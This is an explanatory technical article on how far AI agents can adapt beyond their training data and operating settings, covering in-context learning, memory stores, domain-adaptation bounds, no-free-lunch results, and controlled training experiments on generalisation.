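# How far AI agents can adapt beyond their training data and operating settings

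## How learned systems adapt, and what can limit them

An AI agent is a system in which a learned model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and observing the results. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learned its behaviour from a very large body of text, and often from images and computer code too, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. People give agents work that nobody programmed or specifically trained them to do, such as repairing unfamiliar software or applying the internal rules of a company whose documents never appeared on the internet. Agents succeed at only some of this work, depending on the data that shaped the model and on the conditions of the run, such as the time and tools the agent is given.

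Definitions of an agent differ in emphasis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that an agent make plans, handle tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and work with little or no human oversight. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) emphasises feedback, in which an agent acts, observes the effect and adapts its later actions. The word "adapts" covers several quite different processes.

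### From examples to a fitted function

In older machine learning, the task never changes. Flach's *Machine Learning* introduces the field with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter for junk email. The filter runs dozens of small tests on each message, such as checking for a low ratio of text to image or a web domain with a long run of non-vowel characters. Each test has a numerical weight, which the filter adds to the message's score when the message triggers the test. If the score passes 5, the filter marks the message as junk.

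Programmers wrote the tests. The weights come from examples, and Flach shows how with two tests and four emails that a person has already labelled. The one spam message triggers both tests. Of the three wanted messages, one triggers neither test and the other two trigger one each. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the test results, 1 for triggered and 0 for not. The problem is then to find weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that

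$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 5$$

holds for the spam and for nothing else. Weights of 4 and 4 do it: the spam message scores 8 and the others score 0, 4 and 4. This search for numbers that reproduce the labels is training, and its product is a fitted function from test results to a verdict.

Once training ends, the filter's weights don't change. When a new email arrives, the tests turn it into a row of ones and zeros, and the function turns that row into a score. No wording in an email can make the filter do a different task, such as sorting invoices.

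The training examples narrow down the function but don't fully determine it. In Flach's example, any weight between 2.5 and 5, shared by both tests, classifies the four emails equally well. The choice of weight doesn't matter here because two yes-or-no tests can produce only four patterns, and the training set contains all four. Thirty such tests can produce more than a billion patterns, nearly all of which will be missing from any training set. The filter is useful only if its weights also classify those missing patterns well, an ability researchers call generalisation.

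A spam filter can go wrong in ordinary ways. Flach once found an important message in the spam folder about a paper submitted to a conference whose web domain had eleven non-vowels in a row. Two tests for that feature added 2.5 and 3.1 points, which together were enough to pass the threshold. A filter can also do poorly on new data because of overfitting, where training has matched the examples too closely, as when a student memorises the answers to past exams and then meets different questions. Or the training examples may not resemble the mail a particular person gets.

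The training distribution is the range of examples used in training, together with how often each kind occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data a model encounters in use. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it partly to the variety of real environments, which no training set fully captures. Inputs or tasks are out of distribution when they differ from the training examples in kind or frequency. This is a matter of degree and depends on how one measures the difference. Flach's lost email, for example, was ordinary in its language and layout but extreme in the spelling of one domain name.

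### An agent meets an unfamiliar file format

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to convert a folder of measurements into a spreadsheet. The instrument's maker released the file format last month, after the model's training ended, so the model can't have been trained on files of this kind. The laboratory gives the agent the maker's documentation.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open files or run programs by itself. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness places the request and the documentation in the model's input, and the model writes a short program to read the files. The harness runs the program, which stops with an error because the data begin four bytes after the position where the program starts reading. The harness adds the error message to the input, which still contains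 the documentation. The model then writes a corrected program that takes the starting position from a field described in an appendix to the documentation. This program runs without an error. The agent confirms that the number of rows matches the number stated in the file's header, then stops.

A model can turn a failed program into a working one without any change to its weights, by using instructions, examples or feedback in its input. This is called in-context learning.

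The model's training makes this adaptation possible. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a huge and varied collection. In post-training, they prepare the model for use, partly with sample answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. During training, the model has processed many programming manuals and error messages with their fixes. Reading a specification and reacting to an error are therefore familiar tasks, although the laboratory's format is new. The spam filter could do nothing comparable, because its row of ones and zeros cannot include a description of the task.

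This also makes novelty hard to judge from outside. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a task can be unfamiliar to the user, or absent from any explicit training objective, and still closely resemble material from pretraining. The same difficulty arises with a real system that uses the same loop as the laboratory example. *The Command Line GUIde* (2025) describes a way of building graphical interfaces for text-based commands from their manual pages. A language model drafts a formal grammar of what each command accepts, and the drafts often contain errors. One agent then repairs the syntax, using at most 10 actions, and another tests the grammar and edits it, using at most 30. If the syntax repair fails outright, the system discards the draft and begins again, up to five times. Manual pages for common commands are widely available online, so success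 on them is weak evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar material.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that doubt with *CL-bench*. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents whose content a model was very unlikely to have seen before, such as the legal system of an invented country, altered scientific definitions and newly released product manuals. They attached 1,899 tasks, each solvable from the documents alone. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks it attempted. With them, the best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores are for models from late 2025, but the gap between them supports a more durable conclusion. The models got the facts from the documents, but their ability to use those facts came from training and was patchy.

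### Weights, context and external stores

An agent can adapt in three places: in its weights, in its context, and in memory or tools outside the model.

Weights take the most resources to change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country's new head of state. To correct that single fact in the weights, developers must retrain or edit the model, and either may disturb something else. A severe loss of earlier abilities during later training is called catastrophic forgetting. Low-rank adaptation, which updates less than 1% of a model's weights, takes fewer resources and typically matches the quality of full retraining, according to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to erase less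 than imitation of a fixed set of answers. Information stored in the weights is available in every later run without a lookup.

The context is everything in the model's current input, and the context window is the most the model can take into account at one time. Adding to the context takes almost no effort, but the context can't exceed that limit. Models also use long inputs unevenly, and Zhou and colleagues cite findings that accuracy drops for information in the middle. The context is lost when the session ends.

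External stores persist after a session ends. The laboratory's harness could save the working program as a reusable tool, along with a note about the starting position. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) gives instructions for writing such notes. After a failure, the agent must find the step that went wrong and derive a specific rule, such as searching for an unknown file path before trying to open the file, rather than a general resolution to be more careful with files. Developers can also improve the tools without changing the model, for example by tuning a search component according to how useful its results are for the model's answers.

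Most agents in use adapt through their context and external stores. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continually updating a model, and concludes that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. Even a stored memory, such as a note in a database, affects the agent only once the harness retrieves it and places it in the context, so the note doesn't help if the search misses it. In test-time training, however, which Hou and colleagues survey, the system updates some of the model's weights while it is working.

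### Responding and learning

A changed response is weak evidence of learning. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms, following a rule that may stay the same for decades. An agent that corrects its program after an error message has also responded to its surroundings, but the correction alone doesn't show that the agent has changed in any lasting way.

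Hou and colleagues count a change as learning only if information from one run influences later ones. Generating twenty answers and keeping the most common one may improve the reply to a single question, but it usually leaves the system unchanged. The laboratory could check for learning by starting one new session with the saved notes and another without them, then giving both the same kind of file. If only the session with notes does better than the first attempt, the improvement lies in the external store. If both do as badly as the first attempt, the improvement was in the earlier session's context and was lost when that session ended.

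How much this matters is in dispute. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare an agent that has external memory with a person who keeps a diary. The diary helps if its owner consults it and if the present situation is close enough to an old entry to prompt the search; a lesson that the person has absorbed is available everywhere. They add a formal argument. Take a field with $k$ basic concepts, which combine into $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and suppose each pair has a correct answer that follows from some rule. An agent has stored the answers to $n$ pairs. On the others, a model with fixed weights, working from stored examples, reaches an accuracy of at most $a$. Its overall accuracy is then at most

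$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)a.$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $a$ is one half, the agent must store at least 3,960 of them to reach 90% overall. A learner that fits the rule into its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number it needs grows with the complexity of the rule rather than the number of pairs.

The result depends on $a$. Xu and colleagues accept that a model with fixed weights can infer a general rule from examples in its context, and that once it does so well enough, their result no longer shows an advantage to changing the weights. In the experiments they review, stored text does better than training in some comparisons and worse in others. They also grant that external stores are easier to inspect, correct and delete. For the laboratory, a note that the harness reliably retrieves may be as good as a lesson in the weights, but the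 difference shows when a file resembles none of the notes.

### What "open-ended" can mean

People often describe agents as "open-ended", a term with at least three meanings in this field. It can mean that users may ask for anything rather than choose from a fixed list of tasks, that the agent keeps learning after deployment, or that the system keeps producing novel outputs.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. An assistant that accepts every request has a wide range, but it does not keep learning if it retains nothing between sessions. A spam filter that its operators retrain every night keeps learning but only filters spam.

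Formal definitions of open-endedness mostly concern novelty. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) calls a process open-ended if, at any point in time, it will later produce something new to a given observer. Random noise on a television screen would seem to meet this definition, so *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) requires results to be both novel, meaning the observer cannot predict them in advance, and learnable, meaning the observer gets better at predicting them by studying more of what came before. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this second definition and notes that whether a process counts as open-ended then depends on the observer. In what follows, "open-ended" means able to keep producing new and learnable behaviour or results without a fixed list of tasks.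 Accepting a wide range of requests is rarely enough to show that an agent can do this.

### Settings and scores

Operating settings are the conditions of a run: memory, tools, reasoning effort, time, number of attempts, and permissions. Some are set in the harness, the software around the model, and others through the model's controls. None requires a change to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a related category, "inference-time enhancements", for techniques that improve a system after its initial training without changing the underlying model. It calls the harness "scaffolding".

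Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 10% chance on every problem in a test has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. A model with a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest also has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@10 is about 45%, and its pass@k cannot exceed 50% for any number of attempts. Testing with one attempt per problem therefore cannot distinguish the two models. Pass@k also overstates an agent's usefulness when nobody can identify the correct attempt. A person asking for legal advice, for example, may have no equivalent of the laboratory's row count to check answers against.

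Engineers of automated vehicles specify the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as certain roads in certain weather, and call them its operational design domain. The equivalent for a general-purpose agent would have to cover both kinds of task and settings. It would be much harder to write because the agent's developers do not choose what users will ask.

### Two claims about limits

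Training data may limit what a model can learn to do, and operating settings may limit how much of that ability appears in a given run. To test the first claim, researchers have to vary the training data and hold the settings constant. To test the second, they have to run the same weights under different settings.

Agents can work with facts that were not in their training data. The models that Dou and colleagues tested, for example, solved some tasks about an invented country's laws. The claim that training data limit an agent therefore has to concern its abilities, such as inferring a rule from a document and following it, and how far these extend beyond the examples that produced them. Mathematical guarantees about this depend on assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. The training data are also not always fixed, since some systems generate their own experience for further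 training.

Changing the procedure around a model can improve its results without changing its weights. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements on the same benchmark but solved only 22.55% of the tasks, because a task counts as solved only when the answer meets every requirement. Many failures were near misses. Among the tasks that failed on exactly one requirement, about three quarters of the missed items were local rules about form or procedure, such as a prescribed label that the documents mention far from the main question. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the obligations it could find in the documents, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. With this procedure, the same model solved 28.14% of the tasks.

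Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. With the same amount of computation, a general round of criticism only matched the starting score, and lists taken from other tasks lowered the score below that level. So the model had part of the ability but did not use it in an ordinary run. Success under one setting shows that a model has an ability, provided the setting did not supply the answer. The remaining 72% of tasks are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or some other setting may bring it out.

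In a working agent, data and settings also affect each other. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways that distribution shift reaches agents, and several involve the settings: a tool's interface changes, notes in memory go out of date, or an input is longer than any the model was trained on. The agent's own actions can also change its surroundings. If the laboratory gives its agent a larger memory, the agent may do better because the right note is now available, or worse because the memory returns last year's notes about a format that has since changed.

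## What theory guarantees when new data differ from training data

Most mathematical guarantees in machine learning depend on the assumption that the training examples and the examples a model is later used on are independent draws from the same distribution. For a spam filter, this means next month's emails can be new but must come from the same mix of senders, topics and tricks as the labelled emails it was trained on.

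### What the assumption buys

Under this assumption, performance on known examples is evidence about performance on unknown ones. Suppose a learned rule has a description of $K$ bits, roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a standard bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples:

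$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a 1,000-bit rule is trained on 100,000 labelled emails, then with 99% confidence its error on future mail is at most six percentage points above its training error. With a million emails, the margin falls below two points. Longer rules get weaker guarantees, which reflects the risk of overfitting. A rule that lists the verdict for every training email needs about one bit per email, which raises the margin to about 59 points, so the rule could do worse than a coin toss on future mail.

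The calculation uses no knowledge of language or fraud, so its guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that new mail comes from the same distribution as the training mail. Once the mail changes, a low training error alone does not guarantee a low error on new messages. Agents routinely break this assumption because their inputs depend on their earlier actions and users bring tasks that the developers never sampled.

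### A bound for a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what remains when the distribution changes. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new user, whose mail has a different mix. The existing users' mail is the source domain, $S$, and the new user's mail is the target domain, $T$. Let $h$ be the learned rule and $H$ the set of rules that the learner could have produced. Then

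$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates in the two domains, and $d(S,T)$ measures the divergence between them. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single rule in $H$ achieves. A further term, omitted here, accounts for estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

The divergence measures only differences between source and target emails that change how often two rules in $H$ disagree with each other. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules, between their disagreement rate on source emails and their disagreement rate on target emails, so it lies between 0 and 2. If the new user's mail differs only in its time of arrival, and no rule uses the time, the divergence is zero.

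To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint rule. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement on the target domain exceeds their rate on the source domain by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. On the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

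If the filter's source error is 0.02, the divergence is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the bound is $0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.18$, so the filter will misclassify at most 18% of the new user's mail. If the divergence is 1.9 instead, the bound is $0.02 + 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.98$. This bound is almost useless because it guarantees only that the filter will classify at least 2% of emails correctly.

A bound of 0.98 does not mean that the filter will fail, since the true error could be 0.98 or 0.02. The bound can be far above the true error because the divergence depends on whichever pair of rules the shift affects most, and the learned rule may not belong to any such pair. Ben-David and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews on Amazon, with clothing reviews as the target domain. When the training reviews were for books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well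 above one half, so the bound guaranteed less than guessing would achieve. The true error rose with distance, along a curve similar in shape to the bound's. For these reviews, the theory was a fair guide to which source domains were riskier but not to how large the error would be.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels from the target domain. They train a second classifier to tell source emails from target emails and measure its error rate. If it misclassifies 42.5% of each group, the estimate is $2(1 - 2\times 0.425) = 0.3$. If it misclassifies only 2.5%, the estimate is 1.9. The estimate may be too low because it is only a lower limit on the divergence in the bound.

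There is no similar shortcut for measuring $\lambda$, which takes labelled examples from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt an old classifier. They took $\lambda$ to be negligible for the reviews, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. But suppose the new email user works for a lender and wants to read loan offers that everyone else calls spam. Even if the new user's mail looked exactly like everyone else's, with a divergence of zero, the filter would still misclassify the loan offers, and no test on unlabelled mail could reveal the problem.

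More source data can't remove all the error caused by a difference between domains either. Ben-David and colleagues calculated the best balance between source and target examples for conditions like those of the review experiments. With more than 3,130 labelled target examples, the best choice is to ignore the source data, even if there is an infinite supply. Other statistical methods give a different kind of guarantee by letting a system decline to answer some cases.

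For an agent, the relevant distribution is often a distribution of tasks. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an agent can be "general" only relative to a stated distribution of tasks, a way of scoring them and a resource budget, and that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can make it lose that status. How much this matters depends on the kind of shift. Suppose an agent needs an average score of 90% to qualify and scores exactly that. Moving 1% of the probability to tasks it fails would disqualify it, but would lower its average by at most one point. If every task changes slightly instead, for example through new wording, that limit doesn't apply.

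### No free lunch, and a structured world

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learning. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class classification problems.

For example, three yes-or-no tests on an email can produce eight patterns. Suppose the training set gives the correct verdict, spam or not spam, for seven of them. Two complete sets of verdicts fit this evidence, one in which the eighth pattern is spam and one in which it isn't. If both are equally likely, any method has a 50% chance of predicting the eighth verdict correctly. Under another version of the theorem, which doesn't use averages, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. People have often cited these results as a reason to build a special method for each problem.

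The assumption that all labellings are equally likely is the weak point, because nearly all labellings are noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of strings of a given length have a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string itself. For a table of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in $10^{29}$ possible tables can be shortened by 100 bits or more.

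Real data are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several image collections and data tables, and most of the label sets shrank far more than chance could plausibly explain. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into images and trained image networks on them. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and error bounds based on compression accounted for most of their performance. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with simple formulas, and even untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple rules can handle many unrelated problems, because real problems tend to be simple in the same way.

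This removes a general objection to broad learning, but it provides no guarantee under distribution shift. The theorem concerns problems that a learner can't learn at all, which Goldblum and colleagues distinguish from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simplicity may not help with such inputs. Suppose every training email that mentions a bank transfer is spam and comes from a stranger. "Emails that mention transfers are spam" and "emails from strangers that mention transfers are spam" are both short rules that fit the data perfectly, and they differ only when a friend writes about a transfer.

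### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

These results concern a rule that stays fixed after training, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on what is in its context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory of how in-context learning can arise from pretraining. Each training document has a hidden property that runs through it, such as its subject or format. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this property from the words so far. When a user supplies a few worked examples, the model can infer the task from them in the same way.

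Bayes' rule describes the ideal form of this inference:

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{task}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{task}).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the task's probability before any examples. Suppose it is 1%, and each example is ten times as probable under this task as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 10 to 99 after one example (a probability of about 9%), 100 to 99 after two (about 50%), and 1,000 to 99 after three (about 91%).

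A task that is rare in the training data, with a prior of one in a million, needs only six such examples to reach a probability of about 50%. But a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples are given, since multiplying zero by any number gives zero. In this idealised picture, examples in the context can select a task that training made available but can't add a new one.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text from hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between unseen states. They assumed that the language model had learned the distribution of this text exactly. A prompt made of separate examples differs from the training text because it changes abruptly from one example to the next. They showed that predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided the examples distinguish the right task well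 enough from the others. The guarantee therefore covers a change in the form of the input, but only for tasks that were among those used to generate the training text.

In the formula, the order of independent examples makes no difference, but in real models it can. Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same few examples could take a model from close to the best known results down to near chance. A real model also has weights fitted to a finite amount of text, rather than an explicit list of tasks with a probability for each, and it gives at least some probability to every possible next word. The theory doesn't determine what such a model will do on a task unlike any in training. Researchers have studied this question by training models on known sets of tasks.

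Whether a task had a prior of zero also depends on how one defines tasks. The laboratory agent's task was new if defined as "convert this format", but not if defined as "write a program that follows a specification".

### What a transformer can compute

Bayes' rule gives the right answer to an inference problem, but a network still has to compute it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass. Each pass produces one token, a word or piece of a word, which is added to the input for the next pass. Writing out intermediate steps therefore gives a model more sequential computation and lets it use the results of earlier steps.

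Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) examined this with a simple puzzle in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The input is a jumbled list of arrows, which form two separate chains of $n$ points each, followed by a starting point on one of the chains. The task is to name the last point of that chain. A person would find the arrow that leaves the starting point, see where it leads and repeat from there.

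Under two assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this puzzle in a single pass. For any number of layers, there is a chain length and a mix of starting points for which accuracy stays a fixed amount below 100%, whatever the weights. The same holds if the model may write a fixed number of steps that doesn't grow with the chain. The proof shows that the puzzle is at least as hard as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Most computer scientists believe that task is impossible for the kind of shallow circuit that a single pass amounts to. The result assumes that this unproved belief is correct and that the network's numbers have limited precision.

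A transformer with one layer is enough if it writes out its steps. At each step, it attends to the arrow leaving the current point and writes down the point that arrow leads to. Its accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

The impossibility result means that an operating setting, how much reasoning a model can write out, can change what the same weights can solve. If a harness allows only a one-word answer, a failure on a long chain isn't evidence that the training data were inadequate. The result doesn't give the chain length at which a particular model fails, and a model with many layers may follow short chains without writing anything.

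### When rewards lead to step-by-step reasoning

Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Developers often use outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps that led to it. The main theorems of Ran-Milo and colleagues concern when this training leads a model to follow the chain.

The model starts out slightly more likely to move forwards along an arrow than backwards, as if from pretraining. It can also jump to the other chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 if that is the correct end and 0 otherwise. Following the arrows is the efficient solution, but a model that mostly moved backwards while staying on the correct chain would eventually reach the same end and earn the same reward.

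The positive theorem applies when a fixed share of the training puzzles start within a fixed distance of the end. Training then makes every step a forward step with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the training time needed grows with the square of the chain length. The trained model works from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. The theorem also assumes that the training set has no puzzles of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues consider this condition a by-product of their proof, and training succeeded without it in their experiments.

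The negative theorem covers training sets in which every puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. With such a training set, the model's behaviour barely changes from the start of training, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

The reason is that once an unskilled model has jumped to a distant point, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about its earlier steps. If the chance of such a jump is 30% at each step, the model has a 24% chance of making four steps without one, and the rewards from those runs favour forward steps. Its chance of making 40 steps without a jump is less than one in a million, so almost every reward on a long puzzle is random.

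In their chain-length experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues used chains of 12 points and trained a one-layer transformer only on puzzles that needed at most four steps. They dropped most of the theorems' simplifying assumptions and started from small random weights. When they tested the model on puzzles that needed up to 11 steps, it solved every one by following the arrows.

This result also shows that a model can perform far better than a weak bound guarantees. In the broadest test, seven of the eleven equally likely distances were absent from training. If the set of rules includes two that disagree on exactly those cases, half the divergence is at least $7/11$, or about 0.64. Ben-David and colleagues' bound would therefore allow an error rate of 64% or more, but the model made no errors. It had learned a procedure that the extra distance did not affect. The bound does not account for which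 rule training tends to find.

Larger models gave similar results on a different task. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about three billion weights, to solve systems of equations whose variables are all 0 or 1. Each test problem required a sequence of 14 dependent calculations. After training only on problems of that length, the model scored 52.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After training on a mix of lengths up to 14, it scored 96.2%. When the mix included lengths only up to nine, it still scored 91.6% on the 14-step test problems. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 50.2%, 99.3% and 98.6% under the same three conditions.

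A mixed training set is more varied as well as easier, so variety might have caused the improvement. An experiment tested this by comparing two training sets with three levels of difficulty each. Both included the hardest level, but only one included easy problems. Accuracy was 96.8% with the easy problems and 52.9% without them. A model trained only on very easy problems also failed the hard test.

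Extra attempts didn't close the gap. In another experiment, a small model had already seen worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. After training on only the hardest problems, it solved 43% of problems within 128 attempts (pass@128), compared with 85% after training on a mix of difficulties.

The theorems apply to a simplified one-layer transformer, and their "new" puzzles differ from the training puzzles only in where they start. The theorems don't show that a language model trained on easy legal questions will learn to answer hard ones. The explanation for the failure is more general. Reward can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs and that visibly improves the outcome. Whether a problem counts as simple therefore depends on what the model can already do when reinforcement learning begins.

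### Learning rules and exceptions together

The chain puzzle has a single rule that always holds. Most knowledge also includes facts that don't follow from any rule, such as irregular verbs or the label one company requires on its forms. A traditional worry is that a model memorising such details has overfitted and will apply the rule less well.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a long list of random numbers labelled $+1$ or $-1$. Most labels follow a rule, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples, called "facts", have random labels. The learner isn't told which examples are facts, but it must reproduce their labels and also apply the rule to new inputs.

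A linear classifier, which can only compute a weighted sum, can't fit both the rule and the facts well. With exactly the right weights for the rule, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule. Changing the weights to fit the facts makes them approximate the rule less accurately.

Models with far more adjustable numbers than the rule needs can avoid most of this conflict. The paper studies kernel methods, which behave like a very wide network in which only the last layer learns. Their predictions have a part that is linear in the input and can capture the rule, and a nonlinear part that can store individual answers. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ be the strengths of the two parts. For one common training method, kernel ridge regression, the best balance is

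$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

With 10% facts, the ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts should be nearly equal. At this ratio, the learner memorises every fact and also reaches the lowest error on new inputs the method can achieve. If the linear part is stronger, the learner needs a penalty on large weights to reach the same error, and this penalty prevents it from memorising some facts. If the linear part is weaker, the learner memorises every fact but learns the rule less well.

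Memorising can add only a little error on new inputs. In one case with 10% facts, the lowest possible error for any learner was 20.1%, and the best kernel ridge regression reached 20.8%. But the gap matters more as data accumulate, because a hundred times as many examples would eventually cut an ideal learner's error by a factor of about 100, but that of kernel ridge regression by a factor of only 10, whatever the balance between its two parts.

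Networks that can adjust all their layers may do better. In one experiment, networks had to learn a rule for telling photographs of cats from dogs while memorising random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. The researchers trained networks on all the pictures, then froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. In a trained four-layer network, the penalty strength that worked best on new cats and dogs also preserved every car label. When the early layers were random and untrained instead, the best strength for cats and dogs made the network lose many of the car labels. The experiment doesn't explain how training made the difference. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* gives conditions under which a transformer can memorise scattered facts exactly and still apply the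 rule as well as an ideal learner. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies the same conflict in rankings, where a learner should infer that A outranks C from A outranking B and B outranking C, but must also remember a pair that breaks the order.

An agent's model that has memorised a lot of material may still have learned the underlying rule. A perfect score on training examples can't show that it has, since the networks also scored perfectly on car labels that followed no rule. Only new examples can show whether the model has learned the rule. In the rules-and-facts model, these come from the same distribution as the training examples that follow the rule, so its guarantees don't extend to a change of domain.

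## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data lacks, so they can't be sure that a test task is new to the model. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the data themselves. They leave out one kind of example, train a model on the rest and test it on the kind they left out. If they also train a second model on data that includes that kind, they can tell how much of any failure comes from leaving it out.

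### How many tasks are enough

Early experiments of this kind on in-context learning used arithmetic, which lets researchers count tasks exactly. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) defined a task as a hidden list of eight weights. A small transformer received up to 16 examples of a task, each made of eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. The transformer had to predict each sum from its eight numbers and the earlier examples.

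The researchers drew a fixed number of weight lists at random and built all 128 million training sequences from them, with fresh numbers and noise each time. They withheld every other possible list. Changing the number of lists let them vary task diversity without changing the amount of training.

They compared the transformer with two ideal methods. One assumes that the hidden list must be among the training lists, and averages over them. Each list counts in proportion to

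$$\exp\left(-\frac{E}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $E$ is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If two lists have total squared errors of 1 and 3, the better one counts about 55 times as much. No method does better on the training tasks. The other method, ridge regression, allows any list of weights and is the best possible on new tasks.

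With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method restricted to the training lists, so it was accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the model rely more on the training lists when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but improved its performance on new tasks above that threshold.

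This is a problem for the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a task that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Training rewarded the transformer for predicting as if only the training lists existed. Above the threshold, it did slightly worse on those lists than it could have, and this departure from the ideal let it solve new tasks.

The threshold varies with the model, the tasks and the training method. It was about 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer. Raventós and colleagues found that more layers, wider layers or more weights per task raised it, while a stronger penalty on large weights during training lowered it.

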